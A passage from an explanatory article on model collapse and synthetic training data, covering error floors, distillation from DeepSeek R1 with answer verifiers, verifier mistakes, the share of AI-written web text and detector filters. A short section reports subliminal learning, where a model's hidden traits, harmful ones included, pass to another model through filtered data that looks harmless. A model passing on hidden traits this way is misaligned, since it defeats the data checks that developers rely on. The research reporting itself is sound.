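| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00020 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.010 |

The test error here excludes the noise in the test labels. With that noise included, the average squared error at the floor for a 1% synthetic share would be 1.0001 instead of 1. "Collapse" is a strong word for a loss of that size. The floor grows with the square of the synthetic share and in proportion to tr Δ, so it is a real problem when the share is large or the generator is bad.

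Whether to use the synthetic examples depends on how much data a developer has. Suppose half the examples are synthetic and of good quality, with tr Δ = 0.01. With 100 examples per input, training on the mixture gives an error of about 0.013, compared with 0.020 for the real half alone. With 10,000 per input, the mixture gives an error of 0.0026, which is 13 times the 0.0002 for the real half alone. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, they similarly found that synthetic conversations helped only if real ones were scarce.

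Giving synthetic examples less weight in training lowers the floor but doesn't remove it. If a tenth of the data is synthetic and each synthetic example counts a tenth as much as a real one, the effective synthetic share is about 1.1%, and the floor falls from 0.01 to about 0.00012. The floor reaches zero only if the synthetic examples get no weight, which is the same as discarding them.

### Mixing stories written by GPT-2

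Dohmatob and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. Their original data was BabiStories, a set of simple children's stories made in the same way as TinyStories. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on these stories, then had it write a synthetic version from the same prompts, which contained the characters' names and the beginning of each story. They then trained new models on mixtures with ten synthetic shares, from 0.1% to 100%, and compared them with a model trained only on the original stories.

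Even moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the improvement that normally comes with more data. The team did not see the curves reach a floor, but expects them to flatten eventually, or at least to fall much more slowly. The longest of these runs used about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 32 per parameter. If a parameter is loosely comparable to an input in the regression, that is well short of even the 100-to-1 threshold for a 10% share. The claim about tiny shares therefore rests mainly on the regression theory, which simulated regressions match closely.

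The language model Mixtral wrote the "real" stories, so they were also synthetic. This is less of a problem here because the theory requires only that the two sources differ. But the generator's stories were coherent and close to the originals, so the experiment provides little evidence about worse synthetic text.

### Larger models and the generator's mistakes

A larger model can learn more from real data, but it can also copy the generator's mistakes more exactly. Dohmatob and colleagues studied this with a simplified neural network that turns the inputs into random combinations and learns a weight for each. Using more combinations makes the model larger. Synthetic data generally harmed larger models more when it differed a lot from the real data. This effect can reverse once a model is large enough to fit every training example exactly, although some of the damage remains. In simulations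 with 500 examples, the largest models did best when the synthetic examples were few and good. Medium-sized models did best when the synthetic data was worse. Very small models did not do best in any of the simulations.

The language experiment on model size used only synthetic stories, so it doesn't show what happens when real and synthetic data are mixed. Models with 166 and 204 million parameters did better than the 124-million-parameter model below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above about 30 billion. By that point, the larger models had probably learned patterns specific to the generator.

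*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) measured how much worse models did when trained on a mixture that was 90% synthetic than on real data alone. For image classifiers, this gap widened as the models grew, especially with many examples. For language models with 16, 30 and 51 million parameters, the gap was wider for the larger models at small and medium amounts of training. The paper compared each model with the same model trained on real data, so a wider gap doesn't mean that the larger model did worse overall than the smaller one.

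### How a floor fits with bounded error

In the Stanford regression, nearly all the data in later rounds is synthetic, yet Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error never rises more than 64.5% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this and similar results as contrary to the Meta analysis. The two results are compatible, because the Stanford result is about adding rounds with a fixed amount of data in each, while the Meta result is about adding data within one round with the mismatch held fixed.

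The earlier example with 100 inputs and 1,101 real examples shows how both can be true. The first model's error is 0.1. Suppose it labels half of an ever larger new dataset, and people label the other half. The mismatch has an average squared size of 0.1 and p is 0.5, so the floor for the next model's error is 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025. The next model can improve on the first, but a model trained only on the human labels could get arbitrarily close to zero error as the dataset grows.

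The floor stays fixed only if the generator's error stays the same. If the first model were trained on 100,101 examples, its error would be 0.001 and the floor would be 0.00025. A developer can therefore keep lowering the floor by improving the generator as the dataset grows. The theory excludes this case because it holds Δ constant.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested a way to improve the synthetic labels over several rounds. In each round, the model trained on the mixture relabels the synthetic part, and the next model trains on the result. The mismatch falls from δ to p × δ after one round and p² × δ after two, and the floor disappears. But in their simulations, training on the real part alone gave lower error. The procedure also requires knowing which labels are synthetic, and the real data must grow at least as fast as the synthetic data.

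### Eight definitions of collapse

The disagreement is partly about the word. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the eight definitions they had found to the Stanford regression, once for each way of running the rounds:

| What counts as collapse | Accumulate | Replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A catastrophic rise in average error | No | Yes |
| 2. Any rise in average error, compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
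| 3. Average error that grows without limit over the rounds | No | Yes |
| 4. Variety that shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| 5. A change in how error falls as data grows | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Whole types of real data that vanish or blur together | No | No |
| 7. Rare cases that vanish | No | No |
| 8. Output unlike anything in the real data | No | No |

Accumulation meets the second definition because the error rises a little before it levels off. It meets the fifth because extra synthetic batches don't reduce the error as extra real ones would. A regression has no rare words or types of picture to lose, so the four "No" entries in the replacement column can't show whether a language model would lose them.

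The error floor clearly meets definitions 2 and 5. Schaeffer and colleagues also list *Strong Model Collapse* under definition 1 because it describes a "critical" degradation, but they note that papers often don't say how much worse a model must get to count. The floor of 0.0001 in the example with 1% synthetic data would hardly qualify. It also wouldn't qualify under the definition in Kazdan and colleagues' paper, which requires models to decline over rounds until they are useless.

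*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes another definition. A loop collapses if, after enough rounds, the model's parameters are almost certain to be at least some fixed distance from the true ones, and larger samples don't prevent this. According to the paper, averages over many runs are unsuitable because a developer trains a large model only once. In the example of the narrowing bell curve, the average variance hides the shrinkage in most runs. The field still had no general definition of collapse by the end of 2025, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*.

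The right measure depends on who is harmed. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that invented facts may be especially harmful to a search company, while the loss of rare cases can mostly harm marginalised groups. They recommend that each study report a profile of the ways its models get worse. They expect models trained on growing collections of real and synthetic data to lose some rare cases, though they can't say how many or how quickly. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they think the relation between data and error may change. An error floor would be one such change, so the Meta result is consistent with their forecast.

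### Synthetic data first, real data last

The floor depends on the order of the training examples. Li and Zou analysed the same two labelling rules for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train large models, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example or small batch. In their analysis, the program uses each example once. If it uses real and synthetic examples in random order, a floor proportional to p² times the squared mismatch remains. If it uses all the synthetic examples first and then all the real ones, the error falls towards zero as the dataset grows, even with the same synthetic share.

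In the mixture, synthetic examples keep pulling the weights away from their true values until training ends, whereas in the two-stage schedule they only determine the weights at the start of the second stage. If each real example then removes 1% of the remaining error on average, 500 of them leave 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the initial error.

This schedule makes several demands on a developer:

- The developer has to know which examples are synthetic, which is easy for data made in-house and hard for text from the web.
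- The amount of real data has to keep growing. With a fixed real dataset, some of the mismatch and the noise from the real labels would remain.
- The adjustments in the second stage have to be large enough to undo the first. Li and Zou start again with large steps for the real data. Continuing with the smaller steps from the end of the first stage also removes the floor eventually, but more slowly.

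Meeting these conditions makes synthetic data harmless in the long run, but not necessarily useful. For a model with a single input, Li and Zou worked out exactly when training on M synthetic examples first beats training on the same real data alone:

δ² + (variance of the synthetic noise) / M < (starting weight − true weight)²

Suppose the starting weight is off by 2, the synthetic rule is off by 1, and the synthetic noise has a variance of 30. The first stage then helps if it has more than 30 / (2² − 1²) = 10 examples. If the synthetic rule is off by more than 2, no number of examples is enough. Later training on real data shrinks the error from either starting point by the same factor, so the advantage of a better start fades as real data accumulates.

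Li and Zou also tried both schedules on neural networks. In one test, a small image classifier trained on only 5,000 photographs supplied synthetic labels for training other models. With mixed training, those models' loss soon levelled off, at a higher value when the synthetic share was larger. With the two-stage schedule, the loss kept falling and ended slightly lower than with mixed training. In another test, small language models trained on Wikipedia articles and on continuations of them written by DistilGPT-2, an older pretrained model. Mixed training stayed worse than training on real text alone for the same number of steps. The two-stage schedule came closer to the real-text result as training got longer.

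Another test kept the amount of real text fixed and varied the quality of the synthetic text by changing how randomly DistilGPT-2 picked its words. Starting with good synthetic text lowered the loss on real text, and larger amounts helped more, up to about 200 million tokens. Some of that gain may be distillation, since DistilGPT-2 had already learned from other text. Medium-quality text helped less, and only in larger amounts. Very random text left the models worse than if they had never seen it, even after up to 50 million tokens of real text. The proof that the floor disappears assumes an unlimited supply of real data, so it doesn't guarantee that a limited supply will undo a bad start. Developers who can't count on enough real data can try to remove the bad examples before training, as *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

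## Training on model answers that pass a check

Bad examples are easiest to remove when every question has a known answer. A language model can write many solutions to a maths problem, and a program can discard those that end in the wrong number. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to transfer skills to six smaller models from R1, its large reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers.

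Distillation was already cheap by then. In 2023, a team at Stanford University made a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Generating them cost less than $500, or about one cent per example, but the team did not remove wrong answers. DeepSeek paid a similar price for much longer examples and checked most of them.

### How DeepSeek distilled R1

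According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the process went as follows:

1. DeepSeek collected questions, mostly in maths and programming, that had reference answers or tests.
2. An unfinished version of R1 wrote several solutions to each question.
3. Programs discarded the solutions that failed. Where simple rules could not mark an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, compared it with the reference. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that was hard to read, for example because it mixed languages.
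4. The company added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, which seldom have a single right answer.
5. Each of the smaller models, which came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, trained on the whole dataset two or three times.

The dataset had 804,745 examples, about half of them maths and a quarter code. They averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total. Making them took 5,000 hours of chip time, which DeepSeek values at $10,000, or 1.2 cents per example. Training R1 and an earlier version, R1-Zero, cost another $284,000. Counting all of that as a set-up cost raises the total to 37 cents per example, which still excludes the cost of staff, annotators and the base model.

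The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly:

| Model | Maths contest (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
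| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest model scored three times as high as GPT-4o in maths but much lower in science and programming, so it was not better overall. The comparison also leaves out the original Qwen and Llama models, so it is hard to tell how much each one gained from distillation.

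The comparison with reinforcement learning is better controlled because both 32-billion-parameter Qwen models started from the same base. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts questions itself, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of solution that earn a reward. DeepSeek ran this for over 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, more than five million in all, and the resulting model still scored 26 points lower in maths than the distilled model. During reinforcement learning, a small model can learn only from right answers it finds itself, whereas R1 could supply solutions that the small model would rarely have found.

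Reinforcement learning is still necessary, because DeepSeek used it to train R1, and all six distilled models scored below R1 on all three tests. Other companies have also copied R1's training method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo.

### What the check adds

Model collapse occurs in training loops that take in no new information. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) attributes this failure to the lack of a lasting outside signal, which a strict verifier can provide. The verifier supplies information the generator lacks, namely which answers are right, and doesn't have to write anything itself.

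Suppose a generator is right with probability a, and the verifier accepts a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × w)

If the generator is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted answers are right. The error floor in the Meta analysis comes from mistakes left in the training data, so a check like this would lower it.

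Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with exact answers. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5-by-5 matrices. The model's most likely answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When the model kept 50 candidate answers per matrix and a program picked the one closest to the truth, that share rose to 60.4%. It was only 19.2% when the pick was the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability. So the model often produced a good answer but could not reliably select it.

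Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the generator's single most likely answers. Without a check, even 10 million examples produced a model worse than the generator, which they define as collapse. Keeping only the answers within 1% of the truth nearly doubled the accuracy. With 10 million examples, the new model matched the generator even when the check let through a little over half of the wrong answers.

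Their theory explains why a poor check can be enough. For questions with two possible answers and unlimited data, training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

1 / (1 + w / r)

At this limit, right and wrong answers are equally common among those accepted. Without a check, w equals r, so the limit is 50%. With the verifier from the example above, it is about 95%. Beyond the limit, the model learns the opposite of the truth. The jump from perfect to useless comes from assuming unlimited data, and real models change more gradually.

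Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones gave a better model than training on all the human summaries. But this check required human summaries of all the articles, so it didn't save the work of writing them. The researchers also used the same word-overlap score to select the training data and to evaluate the final models, which may have favoured the selected data.

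Without the human summaries, a stronger model did not necessarily choose better training data. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but choosing training data with it worked no better than choosing at random. Training on the summaries that Llama 2 chose from its own output did produce a model that beat the generator, perhaps because Llama 2 favoured articles that were easy to learn from.

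### Models that learn from their own accepted answers

R1 was much larger than the models it taught, so some of their progress came from the teacher. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* by training a model on its own output. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 111 finished video-game projects. The model then wrote new games, and the team kept those that started without an error, added them to the 111 originals and trained the base model again on the combined set.

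After three rounds, the share of games that started rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on kinds of game the model had never trained on. A program that starts may not be the game somebody asked for, but games that both started and followed the brief also rose, from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, according to a separate model judge that played no part in the training.

The improvement depended on the strict check. The team repeated the first round with a lenient check that accepted 887 of the 888 candidates, compared with 73 for the strict one. The model trained on the same number of games but didn't improve. Adding copies of the original projects instead made it slightly worse.

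In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model also generates the questions, and an interpreter (a program that runs code) computes the answers. Training on these answers roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a new exam. A control experiment did not show that repeating this process helped by itself, so most of the gain may come from the interpreter's answers.

### When the verifier is wrong

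Most verifiers make mistakes, and a model trained over many rounds on the answers they accept can learn to reproduce those mistakes. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear regression with a verifier whose estimate of the weights is slightly wrong. The verifier accepts only labels that roughly fit its estimate. This filtering makes the learned weights less noisy but pulls them towards the verifier's estimate, and they converge to it as the amount of accepted data grows.

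Suppose the true weight is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the first model's estimate is 8.5. If each round closes a fifth of the gap to the verifier, the model's estimate moves to 9, 9.4, 9.72 and then 9.98 over four rounds. Further rounds move it past 10 towards 11. The model would be most accurate after four rounds, but the developer would need real data to know when to stop.

The team saw a similar plateau with handwritten digits. Their generator started with only 500 real pictures, and in each round a classifier kept the 10% of its output that looked most real. After 40 rounds, the generator's output scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real pictures, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Weaker classifiers stopped helping early or made the generator worse. The best classifier had itself trained on all 60,000 pictures, so the method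 mostly moves knowledge from a verifier into a generator.

A stricter check isn't always better. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a verifier that measures errors exactly and accepts any answer within a chosen distance of the truth. Reducing that distance leaves fewer examples, and sometimes less varied ones. If a developer updates only some of the model's weights, the error can first fall and then rise as the check gets stricter. If the generator's answers hardly vary, the check mostly keeps cases the model already gets right. But if the answers vary enough and many of them pass, each round can shrink what remains of the original error by a constant factor.

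Accepting wrong answers can do more harm than rejecting right ones. Zhou and colleagues tested both errors with a 4-billion-parameter model and 944 accepted solutions to programming problems. Replacing a quarter of the solutions with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Hiding three quarters of the right solutions from the selection made no measurable difference, as long as the number accepted stayed the same. A developer can therefore make up for wrong rejections by generating more candidates, but wrong acceptances make the model worse. In reinforcement learning, wrong rejections also do harm, because the program then penalises right answers.

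### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Readers can use *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, to compare how often different checks fail. The $1.30 for a person is the price Banerjee and colleagues give for a human preference judgment.

| Check | Typical cost | Errors | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with a known answer | Almost nothing | On one maths test, rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones | Questions with a short, known answer |
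| Program tests | One run of the program | Miss bugs that nobody wrote a test for | Code |
| Computer-checked proof | One run of the proof checker | Can prove a statement that doesn't match the question | Mathematics in a formal language |
| Language model as judge | One or more model calls | On the same maths test, rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones | Almost anything |
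| Person | About $1.30 | People disagree, especially about style | Almost anything |

Tests of code are less strict than they look. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for a standard set of programming problems, models' scores fell by up to 19% to 29%. Comparing answers also gets harder outside maths. Gupta and Joshi report that the programs used to compare answers recognised only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions, because the same answer can take many forms.

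For questions of style or fact, developers have no check that is both cheap and strict. DeepSeek relied on human annotators for some of these tasks. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) instead uses a model to run three checks. The model guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, looks for factual or logical errors, and judges whether the answer is complete. It repeats each check, and an answer must pass every time. With three runs of each check, a right answer that passes each run 95% of the time would pass all nine 63% of the time, if the results were independent. Repeated checks by the same model catch fewer wrong answers than independent checks would.

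### Accepting 80% or 5% of the answers

When the acceptance rate falls from 80% to 5%, each usable example costs 16 times as much under the cost formula. The table uses an assumed cost of one cent to generate each answer and leaves out set-up costs. Its prices for the program and the model judge are invented.

| Check | Cost per check | Cost per usable example at 80% | At 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
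| Program | 0.1 cents | 1.4 cents | 22 cents |
| Model judge | 1 cent | 2.5 cents | 40 cents |
| Person | $1.30 | $1.64 | $26.20 |

When a program does the checking, even a 5% acceptance rate can be practical. Zhou and colleagues' strict check accepted 8.2% of candidates, so each usable game took about 12 attempts, but the strict check took no more resources to run than the lenient one. The rate can also improve as the model learns. For a smaller model in the same experiment, it rose from 4.6% to 17.5%, which reduced the attempts needed per usable game from about 22 to about 6.

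The check's mistakes also matter more when the generator is rarely right. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the generator is right 80% of the time, only about 0.25% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 5% of the time, about 16% are wrong. Hard questions therefore need a stricter check as well as more attempts.

### What a filter leaves out and what it lets through

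A check can cause the loss of variety that people hope it will prevent. Suppose half of a model's right answers are in a plain style and half are in an unusual style that is just as good, but the check accepts 90% of the plain answers and only 60% of the unusual ones. If each new model reproduces the proportions of the accepted answers, the unusual style falls to 40% of right answers after one round and 12% after five.

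Yi and colleagues had to select the best pictures of each digit separately, because otherwise the easy digits would have dominated the selection. Their classifier still rejected too many of the pictures that were harder to generate. They also cite a proof that repeated selection by a fixed score eventually leaves only the highest-scoring outputs. In the game experiment, by contrast, coverage grew, with accepted games for 48 of the 111 training tasks in the first round and 101 in the third. That check tested only whether a game started, so it didn't favor some working games over others, and a better model could solve more of the tasks.

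*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a self-training loop as a process that removes the errors a verifier can detect and keeps the rest. If the verifier catches mistakes in 10% of answers and misses mistakes in another 10%, then 11% of the accepted answers contain mistakes, but the next model will get a perfect score from the verifier.

A trait can pass from one model to another through examples that look fine. Xie and Hu describe experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write data unrelated to owls. After training on this data, a second model also preferred owls, even though the researchers had filtered the data. The same happened with code and written reasoning, and harmful traits could pass between models in the same way.

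The researchers did not see hidden traits pass between models built on different base models. On that evidence, R1 is unlikely to have passed hidden traits to the Qwen and Llama models in this way. The risk is greater when a model trains on its own answers or a company distils its own model into a successor with the same base. Checking that the answers are right does not prevent this, because right answers can still pass on the traits.

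### The dispute over distilling competitors' models

The most useful model to train on is often a competitor's. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of exchanges with its Claude models for training. Anthropic accepts distillation, or training one model on another's answers, as a normal way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models. But it objects when competitors copy abilities they did not pay to develop, and warns that the copies may lack the original's safeguards.

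DeepSeek had already addressed a similar suspicion about OpenAI in *DeepSeek-R1*. It says it pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. This doesn't settle the later accusation, which concerns Claude. Critics of the American companies also point out that those companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking, which in Anthropic's case led to the settlement over pirated books.

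Developers can't rely on closed models for cheap training data, because the owners can block accounts or hide the reasoning that makes the answers so useful. Open models are safer if their licences allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which places almost no restrictions on its use.

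## The web since ChatGPT as a source of training data

DeepSeek trained on web pages that contained text from OpenAI's models, and every developer who trains on new web pages has the same problem. If model collapse happens outside the laboratory, training on such pages is the most likely cause.

### How much web text comes from models

In August 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, published one of the largest measurements of AI-written text on the web, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The researchers counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so the count includes pages that a person wrote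 and a model substantially edited.

In the July 2026 snapshot, the detector flagged 10% of pages as showing signs of AI authorship. The random sampling error is only about 0.6 points, so the detector's mistakes matter more. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when hardly any could have been machine-written. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, the true share is about 9% if it catches every machine-written page, or about 11% if it misses a fifth of them.

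As a check, Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, largely because both classified most pages as human-written. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both flagged about the same share of pages, that share was roughly 5%, and each flagged fewer than two thirds of the pages the other did. The original detector is therefore better at estimating a total, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel, than at deciding which pages to discard.

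The share varies widely between types of site:

| Domain | Flagged, second half of 2022 | Flagged, 2026 | Pages sampled in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.6% | 4.6% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.3% | 0.8% | 669 |

The .gov figure comes from about five flagged pages, all of which could be false alarms. A developer could get fairly clean new text from university and government sites, but those sites supply less than 5% of the pages in this table.

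### Why published shares differ

Most pages in a new crawl are old. Among pages in the July 2026 crawl dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in 35%. The 10% share applies to a developer who trains on the whole snapshot. If a developer adds only recent pages to an existing collection, the share among the added pages is closer to 35%.

The 35% figure is less certain. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, which leaves at most about 1,500 in the July sample. Only some of those are recent. Sites that date their pages may also use AI more or less than other sites do. Pew Research Center cites a separate study of the Internet Archive that also found 35%, but for newly published websites instead of pages.

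Other estimates are higher. According to hi-tech.ua's *52% of texts on the Internet are already generated by artificial intelligence*, the company Graphite found a 52% share of AI-generated text in a sample of 65,000 pages published between 2020 and 2025. About half of that period came before ChatGPT, so the figure probably describes only the newest pages. Estimates also depend on the language, the kind of site, the detector and whether edited text counts.

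None of these numbers measures the share of AI text in an actual training set. Developers filter pages, remove duplicates, and add books and licensed text. Common Crawl also misses most pages behind a paywall or login. Pew counted pages, but models train on tokens, so a long article makes up more of the training data than a short product description.

Still, Pew's shares are below 50%, the point at which synthetic data starts to slow learning in Turgeman and Tirer's analysis of bell curves. That analysis assumes that developers keep the old data and that the synthetic data are plain samples from the current model, but people seldom publish a random sample of what a chatbot writes.

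### Have models trained on newer crawls got worse?

In 2024, the Hugging Face team that built FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, looked for damage from AI-generated text by training the same small model on Common Crawl snapshots from different years, going back to 2013. Phrases typical of ChatGPT became much more common in snapshots from 2023 onwards, but models trained on the newest snapshots did not score worse than those trained on older ones. This is weak evidence about the web of 2026, because Pew's detector flagged only about 4% of .com pages in early 2024, less than half the current share.

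Comparing models trained on different web crawls can't isolate the effect of AI text. The mix of sites changes from one snapshot to the next, partly because some sites block crawlers. Newer pages are more likely to contain benchmark questions and answers, which raises scores. AI-written pages may also use a tidy question-and-answer style that improves benchmark scores, as some deliberately rewritten pages do, while leaving out rare facts that benchmarks seldom test. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to replace the AI-written pages in one snapshot with human-written pages on the same subjects and train a model on each version.

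In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled test by adding machine-written text to clean text and fine-tuning models on the mixture. They found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the added text, but their experiments were small and the added text had not been through several rounds of training.

The leading models have improved greatly since 2022, while the share of AI text on the web has risen about tenfold by Pew's measure. These models have not visibly collapsed so far, but they could still have suffered a smaller loss. Much of the progress came from more computing power, better-chosen data and reinforcement learning, which could hide some damage from worse web text. For example, a model can become far better at maths while losing some knowledge of small languages. Nobody outside the companies has an otherwise identical model trained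 without AI text for comparison.

Shumailov, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* experiment, thinks large companies check their data closely enough to notice problems early and fix them, so ordinary users are unlikely to be affected, according to Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*. People who build models on a smaller scale are more exposed. Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told Communications of the ACM (2025) that collapse is important but not the imminent disaster that some news coverage described.

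This is plausible for losses that developers measure. A company that tracks thousands of test scores will notice a fall in coding ability, but it may have no test for how people in one region talk about farming. Small developers have fewer tests and rely more on data generated by others. But many of them start from an open model that a large company has already trained and checked, and one round of fine-tuning is far fewer than the nine rounds in the *Nature* experiment.

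### Models that learn from one another

The *Nature* and Stanford experiments trained each model on its own predecessors' output, whereas web text comes from many different models. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) fine-tuned one small language model on science questions and another on school maths problems, and gave both the same collection of books. In each round, both models wrote new text, the team pooled it, and each model trained on a mixture of the pool and its own original data.

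The table gives the loss for two Llama models with 1 billion parameters after 15 rounds, where lower is better:

| Model and test | Start | Original data only | Half pooled text | Pooled text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

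When half the training text was pooled, each model got much better at the other's subject and stayed nearly as good at its own. The maths model became clearly worse at maths when trained on pooled text alone. Vu and colleagues also analysed linear regression, where a model whose own data contains no information about some of the weights can still learn them from other models' output.

The exchange also made the models more alike. When half of their training text was pooled, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Without the exchange, it fell to 0.70. On the shared books, similarity rose to 0.64 with the exchange and to 0.59 without it, so training on the same real data also makes models more alike.

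Models probably pick up skills from each other less efficiently through the web than in the experiment, where each model wrote its text in response to prompts from its own specialised dataset, so its partner trained on text focused on that subject. The loss of variety among models may matter more. Kohli's nine models already shared many mistakes, and if models become more alike, using one to check another will catch even fewer errors.

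Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, worked out which models collapse when some learn from others. They define collapse as error that grows without limit over rounds of retraining, relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data. A stable source is one that never changes, such as human text or a model that nobody updates. Models that keep retraining without a stable source, direct or indirect, all collapse, and so does every model that keeps learning from one of them.

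Suppose three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on human text plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if most of the fourth model's data is human text, but the fourth may collapse very slowly. In linear regression, if a tenth of the fourth model's data comes from the other three, it takes on only about a hundredth of their squared error.

The large developers don't form a closed group of this kind, since all of them train on some human text. By this theory, their models can learn from each other indefinitely without collapsing. But this means only that the error stays within a limit, and a stable source can still be wrong. If a model that nobody updates states a false date, models trained on its output can learn that date without meeting the definition of collapse.

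### Old archives and new filters

The simplest way to avoid AI text is to use pages that a crawler saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and the date it saved a page is better evidence of the page's age than the date printed on it. But these older pages lack facts, slang and program code from later years. Developers can keep them and add newer text, which worked best in the Stanford experiments.

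For newer pages, a developer can use a detector as a filter. Suppose that 35% of 1,000 new pages are machine-written, and the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones:

| | Machine-written | Human | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before filtering | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 315 | 32.5 | 347.5 |
| Kept | 35 | 617.5 | 652.5 |

About 5.4% of the remaining pages are machine-written. If the detector catches only 60% of machine-written pages, perhaps because people have edited many of them, the share rises to about 18%. The percentage of removed pages that are human-written depends on how common machine-written pages are. In the example, it is 9%. In a crawl where only 10% of pages are machine-written, the same detector would remove 135 pages per 1,000, and a third of them would be human-written.

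A detector looks for predictable text, so it is likely to wrongly flag human writing that follows a formula, such as contracts and medical notes. If it wrongly flags half the pages in some small field and 5% elsewhere, the filter itself removes rare cases from the training data.

Myakala and colleagues score a whole collection of text instead of single pages, so that errors on individual documents average out. Their program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of rare phrases falls off, and how much three small language models differ in how predictable they rate the text. It then calculates how far the collection differs from a reference sample written before generative AI was common. A simple method of setting the threshold produced about four times as many false alarms as intended, and a more careful one brought the rate close to the target. The team also warns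 that a developer who removes more text than was machine-written may do more harm than good.

### Watermarks and labelling laws

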